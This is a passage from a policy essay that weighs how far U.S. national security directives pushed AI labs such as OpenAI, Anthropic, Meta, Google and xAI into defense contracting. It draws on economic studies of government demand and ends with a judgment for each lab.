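Labs based outside the United States were not noticeably slower to take up defense work, which suggests that U.S. directives were not necessary for labs to do so. Mistral, the leading French lab, announced a partnership with the German defense company Helsing in February 2025, the week after Google withdrew its pledge. The Canadian lab Cohere was supplying models through Palantir by December 2024, although the two companies did not say which of Palantir's customers used them.

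This suggests that common factors influenced all these companies. Models had become good enough to help analysts and planners, labs needed income to cover their costs, and the war in Ukraine had made defense work more respectable to engineers and investors.

The comparison has serious limits, though. European governments were rearming and had their own AI plans, so Mistral saw signs of demand in Europe. Foreign labs could also see signs of demand from Washington. U.S. military and intelligence offices were testing Mistral's models in late 2024, and Mistral sent the White House comments on the AI Action Plan. The comparison also includes only two companies. They show that a lab could turn to defense without an order from its own president, but not that the American labs would have moved as quickly without one.

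### What economists have found about government demand

Economists have studied how firms respond when the government makes a market larger or more certain. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined three U.S. policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. It compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they did not. Clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases increased about 2.5-fold, but earlier-stage research showed little sign of increasing, so firms seem mainly to have developed ideas they already had.

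The labs followed a similar pattern. They adapted existing models into products such as Claude Gov and ChatGPT Gov, and did not start new lines of research for the military. But the vaccine makers could estimate their reward quite well from the number of infants born each year and the price of a dose. NSM-25 gave no quantity, price or budget, so a lab would have had to guess its reward, which should make the response weaker.

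*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines defense research spending using data on industries in wealthy countries and on French firms. Governments often change defense spending for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects, such as a war, so these changes can help isolate the effect of public money. The paper estimates that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5 percent.

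That figure does not apply to the labs. It describes industries in which the government already paid for a meaningful share of research, whereas the Pentagon's initial $2 million per lab was a trivial share of the labs' research spending. OpenAI (2025) said in October that the sites announced for Stargate, its data center project, represented more than $400 billion of investment over three years. The $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement is less than 0.05 percent of that. Defense revenue at this scale cannot have driven the company's overall plans, although OpenAI may have expected much larger contracts later.

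A third study, *Opening up Military Innovation* by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, is closer to how the Pentagon buys. It compares firms that narrowly won awards from an Air Force program for small businesses with firms that narrowly lost. Winning made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to get further military contracts in competitions where firms could propose whatever they thought useful. It had no measurable effect on either in traditional competitions, where the Air Force specified what it wanted.

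The firms in that program were tiny compared with OpenAI or Google, which did not need an Air Force award to attract investors. The same contracting method may still work with the larger labs. The 2025 agreements called for prototypes across broad areas and left much of the design to the labs, and contracts of this kind seem to attract companies with commercial products. The Pentagon could sign such agreements without either president's directive.

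Together, the studies make it plausible that government demand changes what firms develop when it is backed by substantial spending, but they give much less reason to think that a memorandum alone does.

### A judgment for each lab

The directives had a modest effect on **OpenAI**, probably making its move into national security work easier to justify and somewhat faster. The company was working with DARPA before the 2023 order and pursuing Pentagon sales before NSM-25. It would very likely have sold to the Pentagon anyway, since Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's models to the government. But OpenAI is the only lab that publicly tied its national security plans to NSM-25, and it then lobbied for more government demand.

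**The directives had little effect on Anthropic's entry into national security work but a large effect on its terms.** Anthropic was serving national security customers by mid-2024 and gave its own reasons for doing so. Anticipation of NSM-25 may have played some part, and Anthropic plainly valued the memorandum, since it asked Trump to keep it. The pressure of 2025 and 2026 had far more visible consequences. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, then lost much of its government business over the two that remained. This judgment has the strongest evidence because so much of the story came out in court.

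**The directives had little effect on Meta.** Its announcement came soon after NSM-25, but the preparations must have begun earlier, and Meta had been making the national security case for open models since at least March 2024. Fortune (2024) interpreted the announcement as perhaps mainly an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. Because Llama was free, a wish to protect its freedom to release models explains Meta's behavior better than a wish for defense revenue. The AI Action Plan may have helped with the GSA arrangement in 2025.

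The directives probably moved **Google** very little. It had sold cloud services to the military for years and had never ruled out all defense work. The change of president more plausibly influenced the timing of its February 2025 announcement than any directive did, and competition from labs that had already dropped their limits is at least as plausible an influence. Google has explained itself less than the other labs, so this judgment is less certain than those on OpenAI and Anthropic.

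The directives may have affected xAI the most, but the evidence for this is the thinnest. xAI had no well-known defense business before July 2025, and it introduced Grok for Government on the day the Pentagon announced its award. The Pentagon's demand seems to have prompted the product. The Pentagon was acting on a program that began under Biden, shortly after NSM-25, so the memorandum may have contributed. But Elon Musk already ran SpaceX, a major defense contractor, and might well have taken xAI into defense work anyway.
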